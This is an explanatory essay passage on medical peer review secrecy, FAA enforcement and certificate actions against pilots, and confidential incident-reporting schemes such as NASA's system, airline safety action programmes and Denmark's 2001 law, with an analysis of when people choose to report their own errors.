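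Nobody seems to know how common bad-faith review is. Lawsuits undercount it, because the presumption in favour of reviewers defeats some doctors with good claims and deters others from suing. Counting every doctor who claims to be a victim would overcount it, since Duntsch also blamed hospital politics. If hospitals report only about 650 formal actions a year to the data bank nationwide, abusive ones can't be very numerous, but that count misses doctors who resigned because someone threatened to report them. On the available evidence, hospitals fail to act more often than they act maliciously.

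### What patients cannot see

Most states keep peer review records confidential and out of malpractice suits. The reasoning is much the same as for error reports. A surgeon will criticise a colleague more frankly, and admit more about her own mistakes, if she doesn't expect a patient's lawyer to quote her in court.

The secrecy that allows this frankness harms patients. By the time of Efurd's second operation, a committee at the hospital where she had her first had found Duntsch at fault for one patient's death and another's paralysis, but she had no way to find that out. Even a full report in the data bank wouldn't have helped her, because patients can't look up a named doctor there.

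Suing the hospital afterwards is also difficult. In *St. Luke's Episcopal Hospital v. Agbor* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court held that a patient who sues a hospital for giving privileges to an incompetent doctor must prove that the hospital acted with malice. The best evidence of what a hospital knew about a doctor is usually in its peer review files, which the patient generally can't see.

A hospital could protect frank discussion by keeping the reviewers' names and arguments private, and still disclose that it had restricted a surgeon after finding substandard care, much as many medical boards publish their orders. Disclosure would make a malicious review more damaging, so an outside panel should promptly hear the surgeon's case before the hospital tells the public. The hospital should tell other hospitals sooner, because their patients are the next ones at risk.

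Florida went further in 2004, when its voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents. If confidentiality is essential to candour, Florida's doctors should have become less willing to report errors and criticise colleagues after that vote, compared with doctors in states that kept their records closed.

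## How the US aviation regulator restricts and revokes pilot certificates

Christopher Duntsch could resign from one hospital and keep operating at another because each hospital decided whether he could operate there. This is harder for American pilots because the FAA issues their certificates for the whole country, investigates their errors and decides whether they keep flying. If a pilot under investigation tries to hand in her certificate to avoid a formal action, FAA staff refuse to take it.

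Two orders guide those staff. Order 8000.373C, the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2022), sets the general policy, and Order 2150.3C gives the detailed procedures. The FAA (2022) comprehensively updated those procedures in Change 10. A later amendment, Change 13 (January 2026), removed most of the staff's discretion over certain drone violations.

### From counselling to revocation

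The mildest response is a compliance action, in which an inspector and the pilot work out why she broke a rule and agree on a remedy, usually counselling or training. The inspector must then record the cause, the remedy and whether the pilot completed it. The FAA favours this approach for violations caused by flawed procedures, simple mistakes, lack of understanding or diminished skills.

If the inspector concludes that this won't solve the problem, but nothing calls for a harsher response, the next step is administrative action. In a warning notice, the regulator sets out the facts and asks the pilot to comply in future. A letter of correction also records a specific remedy and a deadline.

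For legal enforcement, the inspector refers the case to the FAA's Office of the Chief Counsel. Its lawyers decide whether the evidence is good enough and whether to seek a civil penalty (a fine), a suspension or a revocation. They can also recommend sending the case back for a less severe action. Sometimes they defer a suspension, which lets the pilot keep flying if she finishes the agreed training in time. A Californian doctor on probation is in much the same position while her board keeps the revocation on hold.

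| Action | Does the FAA find a violation? | How long the pilot's name stays on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance action | No | Three years |
| Warning notice or letter of correction | No | Two years |
| Suspension until the pilot passes a re-examination | No | One month after she passes |
| Civil penalty | Usually | For life, or five years after payment if she settles without a finding |
| Suspension for a fixed period | Yes | For life |
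| Revocation | Usually | No end date |

How long a record is kept, shown in the last column, may matter more to a working pilot than the penalty itself. Airlines have to check a national database before a new pilot starts work, and findings of violation stay in it for the pilot's life. Pilots therefore have a strong reason to settle a case at the least severe level. The FAA keeps a pilot's name on a compliance action for a year longer than on a warning notice, even though the notice is supposed to be more serious.

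This is a better dividing line than the hospitals' thirty-day threshold. Whether a pilot gets a lasting record depends mainly on what the FAA found, so shortening her suspension by a few days does not help her avoid one.

### Willing and able

A pilot qualifies for a compliance action if she is willing and able to comply, and if no other rule sends her case to the lawyers. The FAA gives inspectors some signs to look for. A willing pilot:

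- acknowledges responsibility for the event
- openly shares information, so that the FAA can find the root cause
- promptly carries out the remedy, or agrees to a plan for doing so.

To be able to correct a problem, a pilot needs the time, money and equipment to do so. She also needs the knowledge and technical competence that her certificate requires, or the ability to acquire them through training. If she is unwilling or unable to correct the problem, the regulator's staff must take administrative or legal action.

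Most of this test concerns what the pilot will do next, so it is more useful for preventing another violation than an argument over how much she was to blame for the last one. The requirement to acknowledge responsibility is harder to defend, for the same reason that insight caused trouble in the British tribunals. A pilot who honestly believes that the controller cleared her to cross a runway can't easily accept responsibility for crossing without clearance. But the order's wording, that willingness "may be demonstrated" in these ways, leaves room for a sensible inspector to accept a pilot who disputes the facts but attends the training.

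### What must go to the lawyers

Intentional or reckless conduct requires a referral, no matter how willing the pilot is. Intentional conduct is a deliberate act, or failure to act, by someone who knows that a rule prohibits it. Reckless conduct shows "gross disregard for or deliberate indifference to safety or a safety standard".

The FAA's definition of intentional conduct is stricter than the just-culture approach. Suppose a private pilot knows that the regulations require her to check her take-off distance before every flight, but she skips the check at her home airfield because the runway is long and everyone there skips it. A just-culture reviewer would probably call this at-risk behaviour and coach her, since she saw no danger in it. Under the FAA's definition, she acted intentionally regardless of what she thought about the risk, so the inspector has to refer her.

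That risks leading people to hide such habits, as Marx warned about airline maintenance. The FAA allows an exception in unusual circumstances, but the programme office's director, or an executive acting for the director, must explain in writing to the enforcement lawyers why legal action would do no good. Even then, the pilot receives an administrative action. An inspector who only wants to coach a pilot out of a local habit is unlikely to go to that trouble, and may be tempted to record that the pilot didn't know the rule.

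The definition of recklessness is weak in a different way because it leaves unclear whether the pilot must have seen the danger. "Deliberate indifference" implies that the pilot saw it, but "gross disregard" could also describe a pilot who should have seen it and didn't. The word "disregard" is ambiguous in the same way in the flowchart that American nursing boards use.

Three other grounds require referral:

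- The pilot fails to complete the remedy she agreed to. The lawyers then take up the original violation as well as any later ones that the remedy would have prevented. (If she does the training and it doesn't work, the inspector can simply try something else.)
- Her conduct creates an unacceptable risk to safety, and the director of the programme office decides that nothing milder would be sufficient.
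- A statute or regulation requires legal action. Congress has ordered the FAA to revoke the certificates of pilots who use aircraft in serious drug offences, for example.

None of these grounds depends on whether anybody was hurt. The ground about risk depends on how likely harm was and how severe it could have been, so a near miss can count as heavily as a crash. In practice, severity bias may still lead decision-makers to judge an error more harshly when someone is hurt.

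Inspectors are supposed to respond progressively to repeated violations, which don't automatically go to the lawyers. Violations count as repeated when inspectors find several breaches of similar rules in one inspection, the same breach in successive inspections, or breaches of different rules that share a root cause. A second round of training may be reasonable if the first addressed the wrong cause, but if the problem persists, inspectors must ask whether the pilot is unwilling or unable to fix it. The general order sets no numerical threshold for this, so the FAA, like the hospitals, leaves it to judgment.

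### Retesting skill, revoking for judgment

A pilot can be unfit to fly without having done anything blameworthy. The FAA distinguishes two kinds of questions about competence. If the doubt concerns skill or a technical requirement for the certificate, staff may use retraining, provided the pilot meets the standard whenever she flies. If the pilot lacks the "care, judgment, and responsibility" that the certificate demands, staff refer her case to the agency's lawyers, who seek revocation.

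For doubts about skill, section 44709 of Title 49 of the US Code lets the FAA re-examine any pilot when it has a reasonable basis to question her competence. The process runs as follows:

1. An inspector writes to the pilot, setting out the facts behind the doubt and exactly which certificate or rating the test will cover. The letter typically asks her to make contact within ten days to arrange it.
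2. If she refuses or doesn't respond, the lawyers suspend the certificate or rating until she takes the test and passes.
3. If she fails for lack of technical proficiency, she can give up the certificate or rating. Alternatively, she can promptly deposit it with the FAA, which may let her try again.
4. If she fails a second time, the FAA generally revokes it.

The FAA doesn't regard a re-examination as punishment, and a pilot who accepts the request promptly usually keeps flying until the test. A re-examination can also affect only some of a pilot's privileges, so one who can no longer handle a twin-engined aeroplane might lose that rating but keep flying single-engined ones. If the FAA suspends a pilot while waiting for the test, it removes her name from the record of that suspension a month after she passes, unless another legal case against her is pending. A hospital surgeon who passes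 a long period of proctoring can't expect her record to be cleared in this way.

Judgment is treated separately because a test flight measures it badly. Almost anyone can behave responsibly for an hour with an examiner in the next seat. But the FAA's process for returning after revocation also measures judgment badly. A pilot whose certificate has been revoked normally waits a year, then applies for a new one and meets the ordinary requirements, and the hours she flew before the revocation still count. Those requirements largely test knowledge and skill, which may never have been in doubt. A doctor in her position would have to persuade a board that she was rehabilitated. That can be unfair to doctors, but it at least addresses the reason for the revocation.

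### One runway, three explanations

A runway incursion happens when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. Suppose a private pilot is taxiing a four-seat aeroplane at a busy airport. The controller tells her to stop short of the runway, and she repeats the instruction correctly but rolls across the painted line. An airliner about to land has to climb away, and nobody is hurt.

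In one version, the pilot loses track of where she is because construction has closed her usual taxiway and she mistakes one set of markings for another. She calls the tower as soon as she parks, gives the inspector her GPS track and agrees to spend an afternoon with an instructor. The inspector takes a compliance action, which doesn't affect her certificate. He should also find out whether other pilots have misread the same markings.

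Her case can still escalate. If she does the training and makes a similar mistake the next spring, the inspector might try different training or issue a letter of correction. If she never goes to the instructor, he must refer her for the original incursion. The FAA generally has only six months from a violation to begin a punitive action against a certificate, so an inspector who gives her five months to finish the training leaves the lawyers very little time, unless she agrees to extend the limit.

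Now suppose the inspector asks her what the solid and dashed yellow lines mean, and she doesn't know. Several of her other answers are just as poor. She is willing to comply but may not be able to. The inspector could arrange thorough retraining, or require a re-examination if he doubts that she meets the standard for her certificate.

Finally, suppose she understood the instruction, but she was late, saw the airliner's lights and thought she had time to cross. She crossed intentionally, so the inspector must refer the case. The lawyers might seek a fixed suspension to deter her and others. If they conclude that crossing in front of a landing airliner shows a lack of care, judgment and responsibility, they will seek revocation instead.

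The radar track and the tower recording would be much the same in all three versions, so the inspector has to rely heavily on what the pilot tells him. She may not be wise to tell him everything. The FAA bars its staff from using certain evidence in enforcement, including most reports to some voluntary safety programmes, but the bar doesn't cover a pilot's answers during a compliance action. If she admits that she saw the airliner, her admission will be the best evidence against her, as Vaught's was. Milder consequences for honest mistakes encourage pilots to talk, but they also give a pilot who took a deliberate risk a good reason to describe it as confusion.

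### Emergency orders

A pilot who appeals an ordinary suspension or revocation can usually keep flying until the appeal ends. An emergency order takes effect immediately, and the pilot must surrender the certificate before any hearing.

Under Order 2150.3C, the FAA takes what it misleadingly calls emergency action when a pilot lacks the qualifications for her certificate, there is a reasonable basis to question them, or she doesn't meet a legal duty to cooperate. She must also be reasonably able to fly, so a pilot in prison gets an ordinary notice. Since a lack of judgment counts as a lack of qualification, the pilot who raced the airliner would normally receive an emergency order if the lawyers decided on revocation.

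The FAA may not use emergency powers to punish. If it also wants to impose a fixed-length suspension, it has to start a separate action through the ordinary procedure. The FAA therefore separates precautionary restrictions from sanctions more clearly than most hospitals or medical boards do. In extreme cases it can act even faster. Before finishing its investigation, it may suspend a pilot who has threatened suicide by aircraft, and a senior official can ground a drunk pilot with a spoken order.

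Appeals go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency best known for investigating crashes. The timetable comes from the order and from the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. Suppose a pilot receives an emergency revocation on Monday 1 June 2026, the day the FAA sends it:

- By Wednesday 3 June she can ask the NTSB to review whether the order needed to take effect immediately. A judge must rule within five business days.
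- By 11 June she must appeal against the revocation itself.
- The FAA files its complaint within three days of receiving the appeal, or of a ruling on the emergency if that comes later. She answers within five days.
- The hearing must finish within 30 days, and typically lasts one or two.
- If she appeals on 11 June, the NTSB must decide the whole case by 10 August.

The pilot can fly while her appeal continues only if the judge finds that the order did not need to take effect immediately. She can give up the fast timetable to get more time to prepare, but she then goes longer without a certificate.

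Two months is a long time for someone who flies for a living, but far shorter than the interim suspensions that British tribunals can impose on doctors. The speed of the appeal makes the FAA's power tolerable, because a mistaken emergency order can't keep a pilot from working for a year unless she agrees to a slower process or the case goes on to the courts.

Pilots and their lawyers have long complained that the FAA declares emergencies in stale cases. It is unconvincing for the agency to say that a pilot must stop flying today when it has known about the violation for months and let her keep flying. A punitive action usually fails as stale after six months, but emergency orders have no such limit. The FAA's lawyers could therefore keep a late case alive by treating it as a question of whether the pilot is qualified. The FAA's internal order forbids this, which suggests that someone at the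 agency saw that its lawyers might be tempted to do it.

In 2003 the NTSB sided with the FAA on the general principle, holding that slow prosecution doesn't invalidate an otherwise proper judgment that safety requires an immediate order. That is right, since passengers shouldn't have to fly with an unqualified pilot because the FAA was slow, but the pilot's flying during the delay is also evidence. If the FAA doubts that a pilot can land safely, 200 uneventful landings since the incident should count for a lot, as Bawa-Garba's years of safe work did. Those landings count for much less if the FAA believes the pilot forged maintenance records.

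The order partly does this by requiring the lawyers, after a significant delay, to reconsider whether the pilot is still unqualified and whether an emergency order is still appropriate. A re-examination may be the better choice. The FAA could also help to establish how often it issues emergency orders long after learning of a violation. Its investigation form already records when anyone at the agency first learned of the violation, so the agency could publish the usual gap between that date and the emergency order, with separate figures for skill and dishonesty cases.

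### Did the change in 2015 improve safety?

The FAA announced its preference for compliance actions in June 2015. It argued that accidents had become too rare to be the only events it learned from. To find hazards earlier, it said, it needed pilots and airlines to share information about lesser problems, and they would be more likely to share it if the usual response was to fix the problem together.

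*Aviation Safety* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined enforcement data from four years before the change to four years after it. It also examined data on milder actions from three FAA offices. Those offices increasingly used compliance actions. At least two had been resolving less serious violations informally before 2015, so part of the increase may come from relabeling what they already did.

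More compliance actions don't necessarily mean safer flying, and the FAA hadn't checked whether they did. Of the eight offices that oversee compliance with safety standards, three had begun to evaluate the programme's effects and two had not yet started. The other three had no plans to, in one case because the FAA had not told the office to. No office was in charge of the programme as a whole. Officials generally believed the programme was working, but they based this on examples.

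Cooperation failed in at least one worrying case. The GAO cites the Transportation Department's inspector general, who reported in February 2020 that the FAA had let Southwest Airlines fly for nearly two years although many of its aircraft didn't comply with weight and balance rules. That case concerned a company, not a pilot, and one failure doesn't prove that the policy is wrong. But it shows the danger that a regulator will keep working patiently with someone while the violation continues.

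The FAA accepted the GAO's recommendations to put someone in charge of the programme and evaluate it. Its 2022 order provides for a steering committee to collect and analyse data from every relevant office, and an executive council whose chair reports to the head of the FAA each year on trends, deficiencies and possible improvements. The order addresses the complaint that nobody was responsible, but it doesn't specify how the committee should find out whether pilots now fly more safely.

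One test would be to follow pilots after their first runway incursion and count how many have another within two years. It would be fairest to compare all first incursions in the years before June 2015 with all those in the years after, adjusting for how much the pilots flew. Comparing trained pilots with suspended pilots would be misleading, because inspectors choose the more cooperative ones for training. The FAA would need to match incursions to pilots promptly, because it removes pilots' names from compliance records after three years. That rule benefits pilots, but it makes it difficult to learn whether leniency prevents repeat incursions over a career.

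### The return of mandatory penalties

By 2025 the political mood had moved towards punishment. That February, a business jet crossed a runway at Chicago Midway Airport without permission, forcing a Southwest airliner to abort its landing. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy responded that pilots who didn't follow controllers' instructions would lose their licences.

Taken literally, this threat would treat the pilot who misread a taxiway the same as the one who raced the airliner. It might deter the racer, but it wouldn't stop the other pilot from getting lost, and it would give her good reason not to phone the tower afterwards. The FAA can already revoke a certificate when disobedience shows a lack of judgment, so the threat would only extend revocation to honest mistakes.

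In June 2025 President Trump ordered full enforcement of the law against drone operators who endanger the public, violate airspace restrictions or use a drone to further another crime. The FAA responded on 21 January 2026 with Change 13, which requires legal enforcement in all three situations (Federal Register, 2026). The agency had often resolved such cases informally through education, according to AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions*, an alert for airport executives. Jack Daleo, a writer for the aviation magazine FLYING, describes the change as a shift in philosophy towards fines and revocations.

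There is a reasonable argument for treating drone operators differently. Many have no airline to supervise them and no aviation career to protect, and a drone near a wildfire can endanger the crews fighting it. The FAA had already fined several operators in 2025, and suspended or revoked their licences, for unsafe flights near emergencies, major sporting events and restricted airspace. If the FAA mostly learns about these flights from police and other witnesses, it will lose few reports from operators by imposing harsher penalties.

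The policy is weakest on airspace violations, because that category includes people who never chose to break a rule. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that on 16 January the FAA banned drones within 3,000 feet horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of three federal departments' facilities and mobile assets, including immigration enforcement convoys that don't announce where they are. A careful operator could check every published map, take off legally and be in violation a minute later when an unmarked convoy drove past, yet she would easily pass Reason's substitution test.

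Under Change 13, investigators can still choose a milder action if the director of the programme office and the Chief Counsel's office both approve, so DroneXL slightly overstates the change in claiming that it leaves them no room for judgment. But milder action, previously the easier option, is now the harder one. Before January, an inspector could counsel the operator on his own authority, whereas now he needs both approvals.

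The FAA has also created DETER, a quicker way to settle these cases. Autonomy Global's *FAA's New DETER Program* compares it to a plea agreement. A qualifying operator gets a much smaller fine or a shorter suspension in exchange for admitting liability and waiving important legal rights. This is a good deal for someone who knowingly flew over a stadium. The operator who met the convoy would have to choose between admitting liability for something she couldn't have avoided and paying a lawyer to fight a larger penalty.

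Change 13 is formally a special emphasis enforcement programme, according to the NAAA's *FAA Implements Special Emphasis Enforcement Program for UAS Operations* (2026). The FAA used the same kind of programme in January 2021 to require civil penalties for passengers who assaulted or threatened airline crews. It suited those cases better because a passenger who hits a flight attendant does so knowingly.

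Under Order 2150.3C as it stood in 2022, these programmes generally have a fixed end date, and the responsible office must continuously track their effectiveness. These rules offer some protection against a bad programme. The FAA should therefore be able to show whether airspace violations by drones fall after January 2026, and how many of the operators it penalised could have known they were breaking a rule.

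## Aviation reports that cannot be used to punish

The FAA can use what a pilot tells an inspector against her, so aviation has built separate channels for protected reports. These are error reports whose contents the authorities may not use against the person who made them, or may use only in limited ways. The United States has a national system and a set of airline programmes, and Denmark passed a stricter law in 2001, but none of these protects every reporter.

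### NASA as the go-between

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had agreed to let NASA receive and process the reports, because the FAA expected to learn more if it couldn't see who had written them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators can use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

The FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the procedure to people who might report. Suppose a pilot climbs through the altitude her controller assigned. She sends NASA a form with her account and a strip with her name and contact details. NASA staff first check whether she has described a crime or an accident. If she has, they pass the report on with her name attached. Otherwise, they can contact her with questions before they date-stamp the strip and return it without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else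 that could identify her or the people she mentions.

The FAA has promised not to ask for these reports, and a regulation bars it from using them in enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

The stamped strip also works as a kind of insurance. The controller may report the same climb, and the FAA can then find that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets all of these conditions:

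1. Her violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks qualifications or competence.
3. The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The waiver doesn't mention revocation, and the finding still goes on the record that airlines check. A pilot can send NASA a report every month without using up her waiver, because only past findings count against her.

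The requirement that a violation be inadvertent rules out some conduct that wasn't deliberate. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's commentary, describes a case in which the NTSB upheld a finding that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so he got no waiver. A pilot who takes off without checking for temporary airspace restrictions might be refused one too, because she didn't mean to enter closed airspace but chose not to check. Pilots sometimes win these disputes in court. In *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*, the majority reversed the refusal of a waiver, over a partial dissent by Higginson.

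NASA was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year before the pandemic. One event can produce several reports, since two pilots on the same flight may each write in and airlines can forward copies from their own systems. The waiver also affects which events people report. A pilot who climbs by mistake has good reason to write within ten days if she thinks the controller noticed, but gains little by reporting if nobody did.

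### A committee that has to agree

NASA's reports become anonymous once it returns the identifying strip, so nobody can then find the pilot to retrain her. Airlines' Aviation Safety Action Programs keep track of who reported, so they can retrain pilots. Each report is reviewed by a committee made up of one representative of the airline's management, one from the union if there is one, and one FAA inspector.

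The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a circular that WYVERN's *FAA ASAP Client Guide* (2026) still relies on, requires the committee to decide by consensus. Each member must find the decision acceptable but need not think it the best one. If they can't agree about a report that involves an apparent violation or a medical problem, the FAA inspector alone decides whether to accept it. A union member who holds out for a lenient result therefore risks losing the report's protection, which probably makes consensus easier to reach. In 2018 Congress strengthened the reporter's position by creating a presumption that a voluntary report qualifies, which the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information* reprints. The committee can still exclude a report after reviewing it.

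Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the pilot, not even the warning notice she might have received before October 2015. The committee can require training, mentoring or counselling, and if it doubts her competence it can require retraining or a re-examination. The airline should keep all of this out of her training record and personnel file. If she doesn't complete the required steps satisfactorily, the committee excludes her report and the inspector refers the event for investigation.

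The committee also excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations, and of what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. In a Big Five case, the FAA can use the whole report as evidence and the airline can use it to discipline the pilot. If she was reckless but the case is not one of the Big Five, the inspector may pass on only basic facts such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and the FAA has to find its own evidence. This protects what she wrote, but it helps her little if nobody else knew about the error, because she has told the FAA where to look.

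A pilot who admits to taking a forbidden shortcut can lose her protection, even if everyone takes it, because intentional conduct has the same broad meaning here as in the FAA's enforcement rules.

One pilot's report can also affect her colleagues. Suppose a captain reports an error that she and her first officer both made, but he doesn't report it. The committee can invite him to submit his own report. If he doesn't respond in time, the inspector refers his part in the event for investigation.

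### Denmark makes reporting compulsory

In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television what kept controllers from reporting incidents, according to a 2004 guide to just culture by GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists. Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. The law also covers pilots, mechanics and airports, though people usually discuss it as a law for controllers.

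SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) draws on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider. Staff must report certain events, such as runway incursions, and can face a fine if they don't. A controller who reports within 72 hours gets immunity from prosecution and from discipline by his employer. Anyone who breaches his confidentiality commits an offence, and journalists can't obtain the report under the freedom of information law. At Naviair, the supervisor on duty puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators generally still work as controllers, which helps their colleagues trust them.

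The duty to report applies to both pilots and controllers. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected from punishment as long as they report it too.

| | NASA's system | Safety Action Programs | Danish law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None | None | Yes, with a fine for silence |
| Who can know the reporter's name | NASA, until it returns the strip | The programme manager and the committee | The safety investigators |
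| Deadline | 10 days, for the waiver | Left to the committee; none if the report is the only source | 72 hours |
| Protection | No fine or suspension, but possibly a finding | No FAA action or company discipline based on the report | No prosecution or discipline based on the report |
| What removes it | Crime, accident, deliberate violation, lack of competence, a finding in the past five years | Big Five, reckless or intentional conduct, events outside work, unfinished training; sometimes repetition | Accident, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse |

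The European Union had meanwhile adopted a milder version of the idea. *Drawing the Line*, a paper the psychologist Patrick Hudson wrote for the Dutch parliament, quotes a 2003 directive that barred governments from bringing proceedings over inadvertent violations they learned about only through mandatory reports, except in cases of gross negligence. The directive left national criminal law in place.

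Regulation 376/2014, which replaced the directive, also restricts employers. The Finnish regulator Traficom explains that Article 16(9) bars employers from penalising employees or contractors because of what a reporter has disclosed, whether they made the report or are only mentioned in it. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Each organisation must also adopt internal just-culture rules after consulting its staff representatives. National criminal law still applies, so the Regulation protects reporters less than Denmark's law did.

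For a student thesis, Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 captains from European airlines. The captains generally liked the idea of just culture, but the thesis concludes that it has not yet reached its potential for reporting. Thirteen interviews can't establish how common that is, but they suggest that a legal right may not change much if the people who hold it don't understand it well.

### When silence pays

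The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed the incentive to own up in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A simple version of their reasoning needs three quantities. Let q be the chance that somebody discovers an unreported error, L the loss to the person if that happens, and s the loss if she reports it herself. Someone who cares only about her own losses will report if

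s < q × L

Suppose q is 0.1 and L is a 180-day suspension. If she stays silent, she loses 18 days on average, so she will report only if she would lose fewer than 18 days by reporting. If the FAA gave reporters the full 180 days, she would never report unless discovery were certain. Even a 90 per cent reduction would only make her indifferent between reporting and staying silent.

Kaplow and Shavell argue that a regulator can offer such a discount without encouraging violations. A pilot who is deciding whether to break a rule already expects to lose 18 days on average. If reporting herself would reduce that only slightly, she has little more reason to break the rule, and the regulator saves the cost of catching her. This argument applies to people who weigh the penalties in advance, not to someone who misreads an altimeter.

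The inequality doesn't depend on why she loses the time. Suppose her airline responds to her report by taking her off flying for 30 days to retrain, without meaning to punish her. Her loss from reporting is now 30 days, so she does better by staying silent. Danish controllers face the same problem, because the immunity doesn't cover action taken for safety. If Naviair's investigators see evidence of diminished competence, they can give managers the controller's name. SKYbrary lists retraining, limits on the positions the controller may work and decertification among the possible results.

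Taking controllers off solo duty to retrain is sometimes necessary, since those who can't keep aircraft apart shouldn't work alone. But employers can reduce the hardship. Controllers who keep their full pay, do other useful work and return with a clean file may regard a month of retraining as no worse than a few days' suspension. Employers who want staff to report errors and work safely should therefore keep them on full pay while they retrain.

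A legal duty to report can increase the expected penalty for silence. If concealment added 60 days to the suspension, a pilot who stayed silent would lose 0.1 × 240, or 24 days on average. This still wouldn't persuade the pilot who expects 30 days of retraining. Increasing the chance of discovery has a larger effect here. If q rose to 0.3 because a colleague also had to report the event, the average loss would be 54 days, even without the extra penalty. The Danish duty to report, which applied to both pilots and controllers, probably worked partly this way.

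Most people also care about more than their own losses. A pilot may feel it's wrong to hide an error that could kill somebody next time. If she would give up 15 days of flying to avoid that feeling, she will report if it means losing fewer than 33 days. Habit helps too, because someone who has filed ten reports without trouble is unlikely to estimate her chances of discovery before the eleventh. Confidentiality makes reporting easier by sparing her the embarrassment of seeing her name in a newspaper. None of this helps if she thinks the report will change nothing.

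The same reasoning explains why NASA's system and the Danish law exclude accidents. People will find out about a crash anyway, so immunity would bring in few extra reports. Hudson questions the exclusion because chance often determines whether an error ends in an accident. He is right that it makes immunity depend on the outcome, which just culture is supposed to ignore. Two controllers could make the same mistake and report it equally promptly, yet only the one whose aircraft missed each other would have immunity.

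### What the Danish and Dutch counts show

Danish controllers filed 980 reports in the first year under the new law, compared with about 15 the year before. The two totals are not directly comparable because, as Nørbjerg told Hudson, controllers had previously reported only losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Reports of those rose to between 40 and 50 a year, roughly a threefold increase. The other 900 or so reports covered lesser events that investigators had not heard about before.

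The figures for flight reports are harder to interpret. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, gives an increase of more than 75 per cent over the old system. But *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of the Danish regulator, shows that the number of reports the regulator received halved between 1996 and 1998, after the freedom of information law forced it to reveal their contents in 1997. If flight reports had halved and stayed at that level until 2001, a 75 per cent rise would have brought them to only 88 per cent of their 1996 level. Neither source gives the annual counts needed to check this.

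Christensen mentions no change in penalties in 1997, so the loss of confidentiality seems to have been enough to put people off reporting. It may not fully explain the collapse, because Denmark's accident investigators also stopped sending the regulator supplementary information.

The recovery can't be credited entirely to the 2001 law either. Naviair also set up a new investigation department, briefed its controllers, let them report electronically and gave them feedback on their reports. Any of these changes could have increased reporting without immunity. But the improvement did last. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

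The Dutch evidence supports the same conclusion but is thinner. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned its take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon, writing in *Flight International*, reported Eurocontrol's claim that the prosecution halved the number of incident reports from Dutch controllers. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, was arguing for legal protection at the time. Moxon gives no counts or dates for the fall, so we can't tell whether it was unusually large or how long it lasted. If the claim is right, a prosecution can deter people from reporting incidents even when it ends without a penalty.

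The number of reports depends on both how many errors occur and what share of them people report. More reports therefore do not prove that flying has become safer, just as fewer reports after the Vaught verdict would not have proved that nurses were hiding errors. Suppose controllers have 100 losses of separation one year and report 15 of them, then have 60 the next year and report 45. Reports have tripled while losses of separation have fallen by 40 per cent. But controllers would also have filed 45 reports if there had been 300 losses of separation and they had still reported only 15 per cent of them. GAIN Working Group E therefore goes too far in calling any increase in reporting a healthy sign.

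Safety can also improve without more reporting. According to FlightGlobal, an independent study for Eurocontrol found that European air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. But the study relied at least partly on how well countries complied with safety requirements, and better compliance doesn't necessarily mean fewer near-collisions.

The best evidence that Danish reports made flying safer comes from runway incursions by private pilots. After the reports revealed a problem, the regulator ran a campaign in autumn 2002 and traced most of the trouble to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen counts 23 incursions in 2002, 52 in 2003, and then 31, 18 and 9 in the following years. Overall reporting stayed high on average, so incursions probably didn't fall just because people lost interest in reporting them.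 But the numbers are small, and without traffic figures it's hard to know how much the campaign contributed.

Investigators could settle much of this by comparing reports with events that equipment detects. Radar can record when two aircraft come too close, whether or not anyone reports it. If radar records fewer of these events and controllers report a larger share of them, both safety and reporting have improved. This wouldn't work for a misunderstood instruction that leaves no trace on radar, where a voluntary report may be the only evidence.

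### Pilots who avoid doctors

Immunity from punishment helps much less when a pilot's disclosure is itself a reason to ground her. American airline pilots need a medical certificate, and they must disclose diagnoses, medicines and recent visits to health professionals when they apply for one. If a Safety Action Program's committee learns of a medical problem, it must immediately tell the FAA's regional flight surgeon. The inspector then follows the surgeon's directions.

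William Hoffman and colleagues measured the effect in *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (2022), an anonymous survey of 3,765 US pilots. In the survey, 56.1 per cent said they had at some point avoided health care because they feared losing their certificate, 45.7 per cent said they had sought medical care informally, and 26.8 per cent said they had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. The sample was not random, and pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true percentages could be well below these, though even much lower ones would be worrying in people who fly passengers. The answers also cover whole careers, so they don't show how many pilots are hiding an illness now.

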